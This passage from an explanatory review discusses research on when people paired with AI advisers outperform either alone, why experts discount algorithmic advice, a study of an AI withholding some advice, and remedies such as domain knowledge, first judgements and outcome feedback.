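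*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) shows the same pattern in a much larger body of evidence, combining 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone by 0.23. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better.

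Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was 73% accurate at two tasks. People identified birds with 81% accuracy on their own and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews with only 55% accuracy on their own and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. The type of participant made no significant difference across the 106 experiments they analyzed, which is a reason to judge experts by their accuracy relative to the AI's rather than by their job title.

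Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, but they did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone, so the 0.35 figure comes from a small part of the literature. Both analyses also compare different experiments, and the tasks at which people beat an AI may differ from other tasks in many ways.

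### Experts who discount advice

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) suggests that professionals can lose accuracy by ignoring an algorithm. Its forecasting experiment compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 people recruited online. Everyone estimated a person's weight from a photograph and the probability of three events: Tesla's sales, sanctions over a cyber attack, and Britain's formal notice to leave the European Union. They then received advice and could revise their estimates. Everyone received the same advice, but some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people.

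The online participants gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm than to advice they thought came from a person. The professionals gave little weight to either. The two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate after human advice, but the online participants did better after algorithmic advice. Logg and colleagues conclude that the professionals' reluctance to use the advice lowered their accuracy.

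The accuracy result is based on only three events, though, and the advice on one of them was very poor. The researchers scored forecasts from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). The advice scored 0.08 on Tesla, 0.42 on Britain and 1.55 on the sanctions, which it had rated only 12% likely but which came two days before the deadline. Its average was 0.68, worse than the 0.5 that answering 50% every time would have scored. The experiment clearly shows that the professionals used less of the advice, but it is weak evidence about how much experts lose by ignoring an adviser that is usually right. The professionals were also older on average and nearly all men, so expertise may not be the only reason they resisted the advice.

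People sometimes reject advice they know is better than their own judgement. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes an experiment in which concern about their image made people follow an AI 4.5 percentage points less often. They knew its advice was 85% accurate, but the answers they gave instead were right only about 25% of the time. This motive could be stronger among experts, who may have more of a reputation to protect.

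Recognising good advice may not be enough to make experts act on it either. The experts who checked ratings of teaching videos agreed less with the planted errors than with the AI's correct ratings. But they revised their own ratings about as often when the AI was right (17% of ratings) as when it was wrong (21%).

### Withholding some of the advice

Confident people may be less willing to take advice from an AI that always offers it. Wolczynski and colleagues tested whether self-described experts would accept more advice from an AI that sometimes gave none. Their 455 participants each made eight personal-finance decisions, on subjects such as credit cards, debts and retirement. Every decision had four or five options, two of which were sound. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice.

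One group received advice on every decision. For the other group, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two decisions that the researchers picked at random from the third through sixth. This group had read that the AI would give advice when it judged its input would help. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, where the AI always recommended a sound option other than the one the participant had already chosen.

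| Advice accepted on the last two decisions | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The "experts" were the quarter of participants who rated their own financial skills highest. Withholding advice had a significantly more positive effect on them than on the others, whose five-point fall was not significant by itself. The effect varied with how expert people felt, but not detectably with how accurate they were without advice.

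Participants accepted the advice only 38.2% of the time although it was always sound, but this rate alone doesn't show severe under-reliance. Refusing the advice did no harm when a participant's first choice was already one of the two good options. On the first two decisions, participants chose a good option without help about 75% of the time, so many of the later refusals were probably harmless.

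Withholding advice mattered when the first choice was poor. Self-rated experts who always received advice then accepted 56.7% of it early in the task and 41.4% later. Those who went through a period without advice accepted 60.6% before it and 67.2% afterwards. Withholding advice therefore seems mainly to have prevented a decline. However, these figures come from only 182 decisions, and the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.082).

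The safest interpretation of Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment is that withholding advice made experts more willing to accept advice in general. The researchers suggest that it helped experts accept advice where it was useful. Acceptance did rise more when the experts' first choice was poor than when it was good, but a rough comparison shows no significant difference between the two increases. The AI also never gave bad advice, so the experiment cannot show whether the experts would have accepted more bad advice too.

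Self-rated experts reported less mental effort when the AI withheld some of its advice, with the average falling from 2.64 to 2.14 on a five-point scale. This fits the idea that weighing advice is tiring, but by the paper's estimate, the drop in effort accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points by which the experts' acceptance rose.

A real system would probably withhold advice when its confidence was low, which would change the accuracy of the advice it gave. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 cases, including 10 of the 20 where its confidence is lowest. If it withholds advice on those 20, the rest of its advice is right 87.5% of the time, and an expert who doubts that advice will more often be doubting a correct answer.

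If the AI withheld its advice on the 20 uncertain cases, people would have to decide them alone, and even uncertain advice can be useful. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examines 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence and was right only 46 times. Showing people the AI's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. On these questions, people would have been less accurate overall without the AI's answers.

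### What the other remedies change

A remedy that only makes people follow an AI less will help when the AI is poor and hurt when it is good, and one that only makes them follow it more will do the opposite. Helping people tell right advice from wrong is more valuable because it can help whatever the AI's accuracy, but few experiments measure this ability.

| Remedy | Discrimination | Threshold |
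|---|---|---|
| Supplying domain knowledge | May improve | May become stricter |
| Withholding some advice | Not tested with wrong advice | Looser among self-rated experts |
| Requiring a first judgement | No consistent improvement | Results conflict |
| Involving people in the AI's prediction | No clear evidence | Looser |
| Giving feedback on outcomes | May improve | May shift towards whoever is more accurate |

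Giving people domain knowledge is the remedy most directly aimed at helping them tell right advice from wrong, because it lets them check each piece of advice. In the lending experiment, it reduced reliance on wrong advice, but it is unknown how much right advice people also stopped following.

Requiring people to judge first takes little effort and gives them an answer to compare with the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that measures of this kind reduced over-reliance. Gomez, Unberath and Huang (2023), in *Mitigating knowledge imbalance in AI-advised decision-making through collaborative user involvement*, point out that the method requires some domain knowledge, since people who know nothing about a case can't form a useful first opinion. That may be why it seemed to help physicians judging skin conditions but not the online participants who predicted whether students would drop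 out. Answering first can also entrench mistakes. Clinicians answered first in all seven clinical tasks above, and in four they then kept too many of their wrong answers.

Gomez and colleagues tried involving people without domain knowledge in the AI's reasoning. Participants had to identify uncommon birds. Some could only ask the AI for a suggestion, while others described features of the bird to guide its prediction. Those who described features agreed with the AI more and thought better of it. The researchers had also predicted that involvement would help people tell when to trust the AI, but their abstract reports no such improvement. More agreement is useful if the AI is much better than the person, as it was here, but it doesn't protect people when the AI is wrong.

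Conversing with an AI involves people more deeply than only reading its advice, and it may help them find errors. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which people saw an AI's answer and explanation but could not reply. On every question that the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people who worked alone. In another dataset, 667 people answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a chatbot. They improved even on questions that the chatbot could not answer by itself. The datasets also differed in their tasks and AI systems, so conversation may not be the only reason for the different results. People who did well alone also tended to do well with the chatbot, but the correlation was weak enough (at most 0.64) that some strong solo performers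 would lose their advantage.

Feedback could improve both discrimination and threshold, because people who learn the right answers can discover which kinds of case the AI gets wrong and how often. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that only 10 of the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis included conditions with such feedback. When people received AI explanations but no feedback, human–AI combinations scored 0.31 standard deviations below the better of the person and the AI working alone, but with both explanations and feedback they scored 0.30 above. Explanations may become more useful once people have seen which ones accompany mistakes.

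The evidence for feedback is tentative. Only 24 results combined it with explanations, and the plausible range for their average includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other features of the experiments could explain the difference. Feedback also does not remove over-reliance. Participants in the uncrewed-vehicle experiment learned the right answer after every mission, and those with the more reliable program still accepted about a third of its wrong recommendations.

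More specific feedback may work better. In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues told participants how accurate an algorithm was and let them measure their own accuracy through training and summary feedback. Participants then ignored the algorithm on easier tasks and relied on it for harder ones. To do this, they only had to know where they were more accurate than the algorithm, and did not need to spot individual errors.

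An expert can make the same comparison at work by recording each disagreement with the AI and checking later which answer was right. This is easier in some jobs than others. A radiologist may have a biopsy result within days, but a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.
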